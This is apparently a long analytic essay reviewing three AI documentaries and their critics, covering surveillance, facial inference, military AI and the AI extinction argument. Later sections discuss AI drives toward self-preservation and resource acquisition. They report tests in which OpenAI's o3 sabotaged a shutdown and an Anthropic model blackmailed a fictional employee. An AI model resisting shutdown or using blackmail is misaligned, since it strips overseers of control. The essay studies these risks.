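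GeekWire sent its readers to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, for real disagreement. He does not speak in the film. UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his main argument, that frightening visions of AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. He says a smarter program would not start pursuing its own purposes, just as a calculator doesn't start doing sums for its own purposes.

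Etzioni is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring purposes. But people can deliberately add autonomy, and companies have done so since 2014 because customers will pay for an agent that finishes a job without supervision. The outcome Musk fears also doesn't require a machine with its own purposes, since a goal that somebody gave it carelessly would be enough. Etzioni also noted that the research was at an early stage because no program could pass a fourth-grade science test, but in 2019 a program from his institute passed an eighth-grade one.

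His other objection has held up better. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he calls Musk's obsession with existential threats a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Paine spends a good deal of the film on both subjects, so the charge fits Musk better than the film. Etzioni cited a survey of AI researchers against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. MIT Technology Review's reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not addressed the book's argument. A survey can show that researchers expect superintelligence to take a long time, but not that it would be safe.

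### The reviews and the missing questions

Critics were less enthusiastic about the film than about Herzog's. Rotten Tomatoes counts 69% of 13 reviews as positive. The Los Angeles Times called the film "breezy to a fault" and thought it would teach little to people who already followed the subject, but found it a lively introduction to what is probably the most important public issue of our time. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* found the experts easy to understand, partly because Paine keeps everything so simple. Flick Filosopher called the film "frustratingly scattershot" but valued its history of the submarine, a weapon that horrified the United States in the First World War, though American commanders ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

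Nonfics, a site about documentaries, recommended the film but predicted that it would be mostly obsolete within months. The prediction was right about Baxter but has held up less well for the questions about control. The reviewer also noted that Paine puts the campaign to ban autonomous weapons in the middle of the film, where it is easy to dismiss, and ends with Musk's advice to merge with AI.

The sharpest review was *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI*, from Vice's technology site Motherboard. It criticized Paine for letting people who build and sell AI describe a frightening future without asking them what their own companies are doing about it. Rana el Kaliouby, who runs Affectiva, shows a class of first graders how her software reads their smiles. Paine doesn't mention that Affectiva was developing the software to help advertisers sell products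 such as Coca-Cola. Gourley predicts that machines will displace workers, but viewers don't learn that he had worked on algorithms to predict insurgent attacks in Iraq, or that Primer's early customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm.

In a partial explanation to The Pitt News, Paine said that interviews with leading AI researchers were extremely hard to get, and that many people didn't want to seem too cautious while so much money was going into the field. He knew that most of his speakers had a "vested interest" in the technology, which to him made it more striking when they admitted to being a little nervous. He has a point, because a warning about one's own product is more believable than an advertisement for it, but viewers can only give the speakers credit for this if they know what the speakers sell.

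Vice goes too far in blaming the whole problem on profit. A charity or a government could also lose control of a superintelligence, and Russell, who is as worried as anyone in the film, is a university professor.

Paine told McMahon that a few critics had wanted more solutions, but that filmmakers "don't have all the answers" and audiences can do their own work after a credible, well-told story. This is reasonable, and he did have some proposals, including a ban on autonomous weapons, regulation of work on AGI and more women in the field. But it doesn't answer Vice's criticism, because Paine could have asked Gourley what Primer did for the CIA without having a solution to offer.

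### "Almost no regulations"

The film's closing card describes AI as a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations". Even in 2018, this was true mainly of the United States. Kaplan says in the film that no law requires companies to use personal data in any particular way, but the European Union's data protection law took effect seven weeks after the premiere.

By late 2026 the card is out of date. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses, including most software that infers the emotions of pupils in schools or employees at work, and since August 2025 it has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes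 effect in January 2027.

None of these laws prohibits anyone from building a superintelligence or limits how much power its owner may have. The AI Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover the autonomous weapons that Paine called his biggest concern. An updated card could fairly say that the industry has many regulations but few that address the worst dangers in the film.

Musk had long called for more regulation of AI. Live Science quotes him comparing it to the Federal Aviation Administration and arguing that abolishing the agency would not make flying safer. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The same year he started his own AI company, xAI, and The Decoder reported that he aimed to have the most powerful model in the world by the end of 2024. He has also sued OpenAI over its shift to a for-profit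 model. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Paine includes a similar episode as a warning, in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned racist.

According to Axios, in September 2026 Musk backed a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Musk can build AI and still want everyone to slow down without contradicting himself, because a developer who stops alone falls behind the others. But he now runs one of the small groups trying to build a superintelligence, and he said in Paine's film that the least scary future was one in which no small group controlled it.

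## Surveillance and concentrated power: iHuman

In *iHuman*, the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei worries less about people losing control of AI, which was Chris Paine's concern, than about the people who already control it. IDFA's programmers summed up her question as "Who will control this technology?" According to Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei*, she had five years of access to developers in the United States, Europe and China. She told Business Doc Europe that the power brokers in AI were "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men". Her description leaves out the Chinese entrepreneurs she interviews, who sell facial recognition.

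### Control of AI and control through AI

In iHuman, Schei mostly asks what the owners of AI want, rather than whether people can control AI, meaning whether it will do what its owners want. Making AI perfectly obedient would not solve the problem she raises and might make it worse, since a secret police force could do more with a system that never refuses.

Her strongest example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and a researcher in the film describes how it produces lists of people for political re-education. Human Rights Watch had analysed the connected police app and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door. The day after the film's premiere, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists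 published a leaked police bulletin on the system, which, as far as anyone knows, was working as its designers intended. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps.

A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Musk's plan to democratize AI, for example, would help with Schei's worry but not Paine's.

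Schei doesn't always keep the two questions apart. In the transcript published with Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)*, a speaker near the start says "We will not control it", and one near the end says AI will "amplify the desires and goals of whoever controls it". The first statement is a forecast about much more capable machines, while the second fits the surveillance systems of 2019.

### What faces and Facebook likes reveal

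Michal Kosinski, the Stanford psychologist who also appears in Paine's film, says that by 2025 each person will generate 62 gigabytes of data a day. The figure seems to come from dividing a forecast of all the world's data by the world's population. Much of that data, such as factory sensor readings and copies of streamed films, reveals nothing about anyone.

A little of the right data is enough to infer personal traits, though. In 2013 Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of about 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and answered questionnaires. They trained a statistical model to predict traits from likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly gay. Given a Democrat and a Republican, it was right 85% of the time.

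His claim about faces is more disputed. Kosinski shows Schei the average outlines of gay and straight faces and says that straight men have slightly broader jaws. He bases this on a study he published with Yilun Wang in 2018, which used 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, all of white people. A neural network built to recognise faces turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simpler model used them to predict sexual orientation. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight person of the same sex, the model picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

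Two American gay rights organisations called the study junk science. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov made a more specific objection after surveying 8,000 Americans. Gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up or a beard, and they seemed to hold the camera at different angles, which changes how wide a jaw looks. The model may therefore have learned how people present themselves on dating sites, which is easier to change than the shape of a face.

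Police would not have suspects sorted into pairs either. Wang and Kosinski gave an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the model ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were. Police who arrested all 100 would detain 53 straight men and miss 23 gay men. Kosinski calls his result terrible news for gay people around the world, and he could still be right, because a government that punishes people for being gay may not care much about wrongly arresting straight men.

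He also says in the film that faces reveal political views and intelligence. He published his evidence on politics in 2021, after the film came out. In a stricter study in 2024, he and his colleagues photographed 591 people with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. Predictions from the photographs correlated with political views at about 0.22, so they accounted for about 5% of the differences between people. The correlation is real but far too weak to identify a dissident at a railway station. The film gives no evidence for his claim about intelligence.

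Kosinski answers comparisons with phrenology, the old practice of judging character from the skull, by saying that bad arguments for a claim don't make it false. That is correct, but it isn't evidence for the claim. He is less convincing when he concludes that "privacy is gone" and society should prepare for life without it. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer sexual orientation or political opinions from people's faces. The law can't make the inference impossible, but it can stop an employer from using it openly.

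### Elections

Advertisers on Facebook can show different messages to different kinds of people. Schei uses news clips and the whistleblower Christopher Wylie to suggest that Cambridge Analytica turned this into a political weapon. Kosinski, whose research supposedly inspired the company, says it was one of hundreds of companies using such methods. Neither estimates how many votes, if any, were changed.

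Kosinski, Sandra Matz and others had published an experiment on the method in 2017. They matched advertisements to the personalities of 3.5 million Facebook users and reported up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than with mismatched ones. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's software had decided who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start. It is also easier to influence people's make-up purchases than their votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections.

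Kosinski's other claim, that Facebook itself could move millions of votes by slightly changing its software, has better support. In 2010 the company showed 61 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had done so. Researchers estimated that this brought roughly 340,000 more people to the polls. That is well short of millions, and the effect was on turnout, not opinions. But a company that showed the reminder only to one party's supporters might decide a close election, so the platform's owner has more power than a client such as Cambridge Analytica.

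The mathematician Silvija Seres goes further, in a line quoted by 500 Days of Film: "When somebody controls what you read, they also control what you think." In 2020 researchers gave a group of Facebook users a feed in date order for three months. The users saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

### Policing and Palantir

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones will happen. iHuman objects that these records also reflect where officers have patrolled. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, but police have recorded 60 cases in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more. If the commander divides next month's patrols 60 to 40, officers will find roughly 60 and 40 cases again, and the forecast will look accurate. If the commander instead sends every spare patrol to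 the first district, the gap in recorded cases will grow.

Schei explains this loop without showing that it happens. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had tested it in a 2016 simulation, using drug arrests in Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a leading program. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally. The problem should be smaller for burglary, which victims report wherever the patrols are, and PredPol's makers said they didn't use drug offences. A trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols sent by the software and those sent by human analysts, though both methods could have been biased.

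Palantir sells software that joins separate databases, so an official can see a person's address, relatives, travel and social media in one place. A speaker in the film says the only way to deport millions of immigrants is with a lot of intelligence, "and that's where Palantir comes in". The film's evidence is mostly about the company's connections. The CIA's investment arm was an early backer, and the co-founder Peter Thiel supported Donald Trump. But Palantir had worked for the US immigration authorities since 2014, and in 2025 they gave it a contract worth about $30 million for software to help choose whom to deport and track who had left.

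Palantir says that its customers own the data and decide how to use it. This is a fair answer to the charge that the company spies on people for its own purposes, but it doesn't answer Schei's objection. If the government makes every decision, the only limit on the software's use is the government's own restraint.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a video in which a computer has replaced someone's face or made it move differently. Typically, a program is trained on many pictures of two people to separate expressions from faces, and then draws one person's face with the other's expression. Hao Li, a computer scientist who makes deepfakes, tells Schei that they can be funny or spread fake news. He adds that government and military intelligence agencies pay for much of his research.

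Schei also uses the words of a fake Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele in a 2018 video, who warns that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything. The video shows convincingly that the technique works, but shows little about who would suffer from it. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography, which a news clip in the film mentions in a sentence. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude pictures took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission. Deepfakes fit the film's thesis less well than its other examples, because almost anyone with a computer can now make them.

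### Google and the drones

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to use AI to find objects in drone footage. A defence official in the film says one sensor could film an entire city, but three teams of seven people could process only 15% of the material. Google joined the project in 2017. A political reporter describes internal emails in which the company expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, while it told employees the deal was worth $9 million at most. This accusation of secrecy is the best documented in the film. The speakers then discuss swarms of drones that might take over a city by themselves, but offer only conjecture.

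An engineer also reads from his resignation letter over Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. After thousands of employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it wouldn't renew the Maven contract, and in July 2019 it told the US Senate that it had ended Dragonfly. Employees had therefore won both disputes before the premiere, which makes the companies look less unstoppable than they do in the film. The victory was partly temporary, because in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

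Maven continued without Google, using Palantir's software. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, it helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, though even software that works correctly can speed up an attack on the wrong building.

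Another speaker says that at least $150 billion of investment backs China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan contains a similar number, but as a target for the AI industry's yearly output, which it sets at one trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion. Kempler came away convinced that America would be the big loser and China the big winner. In late 2026 American companies still have the strongest models by a small margin.

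### Schmidhuber and Sutskever

Jürgen Schmidhuber helped invent LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, which phones used for years to recognise speech. He tells Schei that he has wanted since boyhood to build something smarter than himself and then retire. His AI would learn to improve the way it learns, and then improve the way it improves. He also gives robots "artificial curiosity", so that they explore and set themselves problems as a baby does. He says that machines need this freedom to become very smart, but that it makes their behaviour hard to predict.

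This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber. He describes himself as "a little stepping stone" towards greater complexity in the universe, and expects AI to spread through space where people can't follow. He asks whether Einstein's parents were responsible for what Einstein did. But they could not have known what he would do, while Schmidhuber publicly predicts what his successors' machines will do, and a developer can test a machine and decide not to release it. Complexity is also a strange thing to value for its own sake, since a galaxy full of intricate machines that felt nothing might be no better than an empty one.

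He thinks regulation is impossible because curious scientists will ignore it and armies will fear falling behind. The same pressures applied to nuclear weapons, yet only North Korea has tested one since 1998. Advanced AI may be similarly hard to hide if Ilya Sutskever is right about how large it will be.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the first AGIs to be huge data centres that use as much electricity as 10 million homes. At American rates of consumption, that is about 12 gigawatts. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for 10 gigawatts of data centres, a scale that must have seemed extravagant in 2019. Sutskever also thinks it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will eventually cover the entire surface of the earth.

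Like Schmidhuber, Sutskever expects autonomous machines with their own goals, but he is much more concerned about what those goals will be. People love animals, he says, but don't ask their permission before building a highway, and by default AGIs will treat people the same way. The analogy doesn't show that indifference is the default, since animals didn't design people. Sutskever supports that claim with natural selection, arguing that unless developers program the first AGIs correctly, evolution will favour those that put their own survival first.

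For now, companies do the selecting by keeping the models that customers want and retiring the others, which is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild. His argument would be much stronger for AIs that copied themselves from computer to computer without anyone's permission. He also warns that teams racing to build AGI will have less time to make it care about people, and wants several countries to build it together. He says that "the future is going to be good for the AIs regardless," and that it would be nice if it were good for humans too.

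Sutskever also worries about the owners, and says AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships", a fear close to Musk's of an immortal dictator. But his main remedy is to align the goals of AGIs "with our goals", which leaves open whose goals those are. AGIs aligned with a dictator's goals would make the dictatorship more stable.

### Rights and accountability

The lawyers and journalists in Schei's film address that gap. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote in a report published a month before the premiere that big technology companies operated in an almost "human rights-free zone". The film ends with a similar plea to apply existing human rights to the new technologies. Ben Wizner, of the American Civil Liberties Union, represents Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist,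 had called Facebook, Twitter and YouTube the "digital arms dealers of the modern age" in a 2018 newspaper column.

The case for accountability doesn't depend on when or whether AGI arrives. One speaker describes a "surveillance time machine", in which a government with enough stored camera footage can pick someone who was under no suspicion and reconstruct their movements over the past five years. Deleting the footage after a month would prevent this, no matter how capable the software became.

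Another speaker complains that Chinese citizens can't challenge their social credit rating and may learn of it only when they try to buy a plane ticket. China had blacklists, mainly of people who had disobeyed court orders to pay, and some local experiments with scores, but it never had the single national score that many Western viewers imagine. The complaint is still reasonable, because someone wrongly put on a blacklist needs a way to appeal.

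Rights help less in places like Xinjiang, where no independent court will enforce them, or against an AI that nobody controls. Schmidhuber is right that a powerful army may ignore a rule, but most employers, landlords and city police forces can't, and much of the film is about the kinds of decisions they make.

### The animated figure and the reviews

According to Stash's *“iHuman” A.I Awakening Doc Sequences by Rebel Unit*, Schei commissioned an abstract depiction of a fictional AI waking up. Theodor Groeneboom and his team started with small seeds that grow into complex structures, then worked towards human-like forms without making the character too much like a person. The character becomes steadily more independent during the film.

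One Room With A View compared the animated figure to a monster by H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*, and found the film "informative but unhelpful" because it doesn't suggest anything viewers can do. 500 Days of Film called the animation stunning and unsettling. Halifax Bloggers wrote that the beautiful images and synthesizer music made the frightening material easier to absorb, but that the film still felt like an anxious lecture with too few real examples. None of these critics seems to have learned much about AI from the figure. It also works against Schei's main argument, because a creature that grows by itself illustrates the future Schmidhuber describes, whereas people owned the system in Xinjiang.

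Cath Clarke gave the film three stars out of five in the Guardian and, as quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, called "the range and calibre" of the interviews its "real coup". Screen Daily introduced the film as wide-ranging. Business Doc Europe interviewed Schei without rating the film and called her assessment of AI "sobering, some may argue terrifying".

Cinema Bang thought Schei had chosen most speakers for their suspicion of AI, and that a closing caption saying Google and Facebook had refused to comment only confirmed the film's one-sidedness. The criticism of the caption is a little unfair, since she could hardly include executives who wouldn't talk. Taylor (2020), in *iHuman (2019)*, gave the film four stars and found its message positive, because AI has made people re-examine what being human means. Taylor also called Sutskever a "psychographic specialist", which describes Kosinski's work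 much better. The mistake is easy to make because the film cuts so often between surveillance and building AGI.

Schei told Business Doc Europe that most of the money in AI went into "spying, brainwashing and killing", a phrase one of the film's speakers also uses. The claim holds only if "brainwashing" includes advertising, which supplied most of Google's and Facebook's income. She acknowledged that AI might help cure cancer, but didn't want society to rely on it until people had dealt with bias and the power of its owners.

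### Sutskever after the film

Schei reused her interviews with Sutskever in a short film for the Guardian, which put it on YouTube on 2 November 2023. The description of The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023) states that the interviews are part of *iHuman*, and FlickList's *Ilya* dates them to between 2016 and 2019. The short mixes them with newer material about ChatGPT, so a viewer could easily mistake a remark several years old for Sutskever's reaction to ChatGPT.

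Fifteen days later, Sutskever and three other members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal authority over the company, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The episode would have suited a film about who controls AI, because the people with formal control couldn't use it.

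Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Yu (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that he planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. In the film, he based much of his confidence on faster computers. He now thinks that enlarging today's language models brings diminishing returns, and is looking for a different way for machines to learn, though he still wants the computers. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) covers the hardware side of the deal.

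The new company gives Sutskever more say over safety than he had at OpenAI, but it adds another team to the race he warned about. Its plan to avoid commercial products may not last. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and could soon unveil its first product.

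## Whether AI could end humanity: We Need to Talk About A.I.

In *iHuman*, Ilya Sutskever warns that AGIs may treat people the way people treat animals. Leanne Pooley, a Canadian-born director based in Auckland, made that danger the main subject of *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, which went online in 2020. IMDb lists 22 speakers besides the narrator. Pooley cuts between their separate interviews so quickly that Jeffrey Sanzel, reviewing the film for TBR News Media, describes it as "fervently bouncing from one opinion to an alternate point-of-view".

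Sanzel reports a constant complaint in the film that Hollywood has "hijacked" the discussion of AI by making people think of rebellious machines. Pooley still relies heavily on Hollywood. Keir Dullea narrates and keeps returning to HAL, his character's opponent in *2001*. In a clip from the film, James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, calls the idea of weaponised AI "terrifying".

Between the debates, Pooley shows the training of BabyX, a simulated toddler from Mark Sagar's team in Auckland. Sanzel found it fascinating and chilling because it seems almost human. An animated face that smiles back is no better evidence of what a program can do than the replies of ELIZA, which also seemed to understand people.

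The film also spends a lot of time on whether machines could be conscious. In Sanzel's account, this comes up even with the trolley problem, the puzzle of whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, appears in a clip on this subject, according to his website's *Universal Pictures Documentary* (2020). A car can follow a rule such as braking in a straight line without being conscious, just as a chess program can find the winning move without feeling anything. A machine could also be dangerous without being conscious.

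### The argument

The extinction argument goes back at least to 1965. That year the British mathematician I. J. Good, who also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, wrote that the first machine to surpass people in intelligence would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In the modern version of the argument, human-level AI is possible because the brain is a physical system and other physical systems could do what it does. Such an AI could do AI research, and so could its improved successors, until machines were far more capable than people. A very capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Its goal might not match what people want, since nobody knows how to guarantee that it does. The machine could then destroy humanity because people were in the way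 of its goal, even if it had no hostility toward them.

The sceptics in the film reject different parts of this argument. The reviewers rarely say who makes which point on screen, but most of the main speakers have published their views.

### How hard the machines are to build

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, objects to the timetable. He co-founded the companies that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Baxter, the robot that Chris Paine's film overrates. He thinks human-level AI is possible, but in 2014 he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he argues that people overestimate programs because they judge them as they would a person. Someone who can tell you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee can also tell you whether a frisbee is edible, but a program that labelled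 the photograph correctly in 2017 could not answer that second question.

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, had already replied to this kind of objection in his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He assumes only that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the highest possible intelligence. His conclusion doesn't depend on how fast the machines improve. He says nobody would find the delay very comforting if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in 50 years. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, adds in *Life 3.0* that making such machines safe may itself take decades.

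Both replies are good if people can do useful safety work long before the machines exist. Brooks doubts that superintelligence will take anyone by surprise. He expects a long series of merely annoying machines first, and thinks people will adjust the machines and the world around them along the way. That would be much less reassuring if several steps happened in a single year than if each took ten years.

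Brooks published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he still expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes him as saying that this is "so much harder than most people imagine". Brooks, one of whose companies has sold 55 million cleaning robots, has seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home. Even Waymo's driverless taxis depend on staff who send them instructions remotely, and on gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers leave open.

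Like Ray Kurzweil, Brooks grades his own predictions. In many of them he says only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so slow progress always counts as a success. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%, so the forecast is correct, but he admits that it was probably far too optimistic.

Brooks's predictions about software have held up less well. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that he correctly expected a new "big thing" in AI no earlier than 2023, but had no idea that it would be large language models. Those models can now explain why nobody should eat a frisbee, and they can do many kinds of skilled computer work. His "few hundred years" estimate is now very hard to defend for that kind of intelligence, though he has been closer to right about robots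 than the enthusiasts have.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran the Humans and Autonomy Lab at Duke University, objects to the idea that such machines are competent. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, her 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, describes cars already in use that brake hard for obstacles that aren't there. Engineers struggle to predict such failures. She argues that a system that estimates what is likely is not exercising judgement when it meets something unfamiliar. She also thinks that automation partly replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes.

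Cummings is describing a weakness in particular systems. If all future AI shared it, the extinction argument would fail, because a machine that a strange street corner can confuse will not outwit every government. But Harris can answer that his argument only requires AI to keep improving. AI models still make odd mistakes, yet they now finish programming jobs that take a person a day, which requires noticing and fixing many mistakes along the way. Cummings's warning is most convincing when applied to a different danger, that people will trust an unreliable machine with something important.

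### Machines that improve machines

The results of recursive self-improvement depend heavily on how much each machine improves on the last. If each AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the 50th successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability levels off at about 21% above the original.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers, another of Pooley's speakers, identified this as the crucial assumption. The argument works only if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers took the possibility seriously but listed several things that could prevent it, including diminishing returns and people deciding not to build the machines.

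An intelligence explosion also depends on how long each generation of AI takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into two years. In practice, making chips and running experiments would still take time. Exponential trends can also end because demand runs out, as Brooks shows with the iPod. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year to 160 gigabytes in 2007, and at that pace it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. It didn't, because hardly anyone wanted to carry that much music. Weak demand seems less likely to limit AI, since companies would pay for much more intelligence than they can get now.

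In 2020 both sides were largely guessing about whether AI could speed up AI research, but they now have some measurements. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator, gave a set of mostly software tasks to AI models and measured the length of each task by how long it took people. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

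A model that can do a task doesn't necessarily speed up the people who already do it. In another METR study from 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer when using the tools. Those tools are long out of date, though, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

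AI already does part of the work of AI research, so sceptics can no longer reasonably call the process imaginary, but it won't necessarily keep accelerating. For that, a laboratory that became twice as fast would have to become four times as fast, and then eight, with each doubling taking no longer than the one before. Even a clear first doubling wouldn't settle whether this will happen. If AIs are slower to learn to invent new methods than to write code, that part of the work will still move at the pace of human researchers.

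### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

The argument about goals came from Omohundro (2007). In *The Basic AI Drives*, written for a 2008 conference, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", or tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". Such a system would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, keep itself running and acquire resources. Even if it did not enjoy power or fear death, it would do these things because they are useful for nearly any purpose.

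His example was a robot built to play chess. The MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky had a more striking one, in which someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. If the machine were far more capable than people and had no other goal, it would have reason to get more computers by whatever means work, because they would let it search faster. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it another task, since it might then never find the proof. It wouldn't need to dislike people to act against them, because they use land and electricity that could run computers. Even after finding a proof, it could go on checking, because being 99.99% sure is better than being 99.9% sure.

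Today's AI models help mathematicians prove hard theorems and stop once they have a proof, so a machine can be very good at mathematics without treating it as the only thing that matters. This is weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because today's models can't take over the world's computers, and a system that could might behave differently.

The abstract of Omohundro's paper is about sufficiently advanced AIs, but critics have sometimes attacked a claim he didn't make. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, describes the paper as being about the kind of AIs that already exist. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two real exceptions to the drives, though neither would be much use to a company that wants to sell the AI: an AI might aim to consume as little as it can, or to keep its own intelligence to a minimum.

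Omohundro says the tendencies appear *unless* someone counteracts them. A more promising objection, then, is that engineers should counteract them, for instance by making a machine that accepts being switched off. This is difficult because the machine has a reason to get someone to press the off switch if it gains too much from obeying it, and a reason to stop them if it gains too little. Stuart Russell, who also appears in the film, proposes in *Human Compatible* that the machine should be unsure what people want. It would then treat an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was about to do something wrong. The idea works as long as the machine stays unsure, and nobody yet knows how to build that uncertainty reliably into a model trained as today's are.

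Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a similar scenario in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. Training had probably rewarded the model for finishing tasks, which would explain the sabotage without assuming a desire to survive. This illustrates Omohundro's argument, as does the drop from 79 to 7, because counteracting the tendency greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

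Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who is very hostile to predictions of AI doom, warns against reading too much into such tests. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she reviews *The AI Doc*, a more recent documentary in which a speaker says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. She objects that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. Viewers should have heard this. But a test can be useful even when researchers set out to produce a bad result. Like a car crash test, it shows what can happen, though not how often it will.

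### Destruction without malice

Oren Etzioni, who was missing from Paine's film, appears in Pooley's. He has long argued that an intelligent program need not have purposes of its own. Tegmark answers in *Life 3.0* that a machine can pursue a goal in the only sense that matters here, as a heat-seeking missile does, and that nobody under fire from one would care whether it felt anything. He thinks we should fear a machine's competence, not its malice. In his example, an engineer who has nothing against ants floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam and drowns the ants there. Harris uses a building site instead, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Movie Review*, *The AI Doc* uses a highway.

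People who use the ant comparison seldom mention its weakness, that there are still plenty of ants. People destroy anthills where they want to build and ignore ants everywhere else. On this evidence, a superintelligence might push people aside without exterminating them. Tegmark's side can reply that people, unlike ants, could fight back by switching the machine off or building a rival to it. Large animals that competed with humans or needed a lot of land have also fared much worse than ants. Still, indifference alone would not lead to extinction. The machine would also have to try to take nearly everything or treat people as a serious threat.

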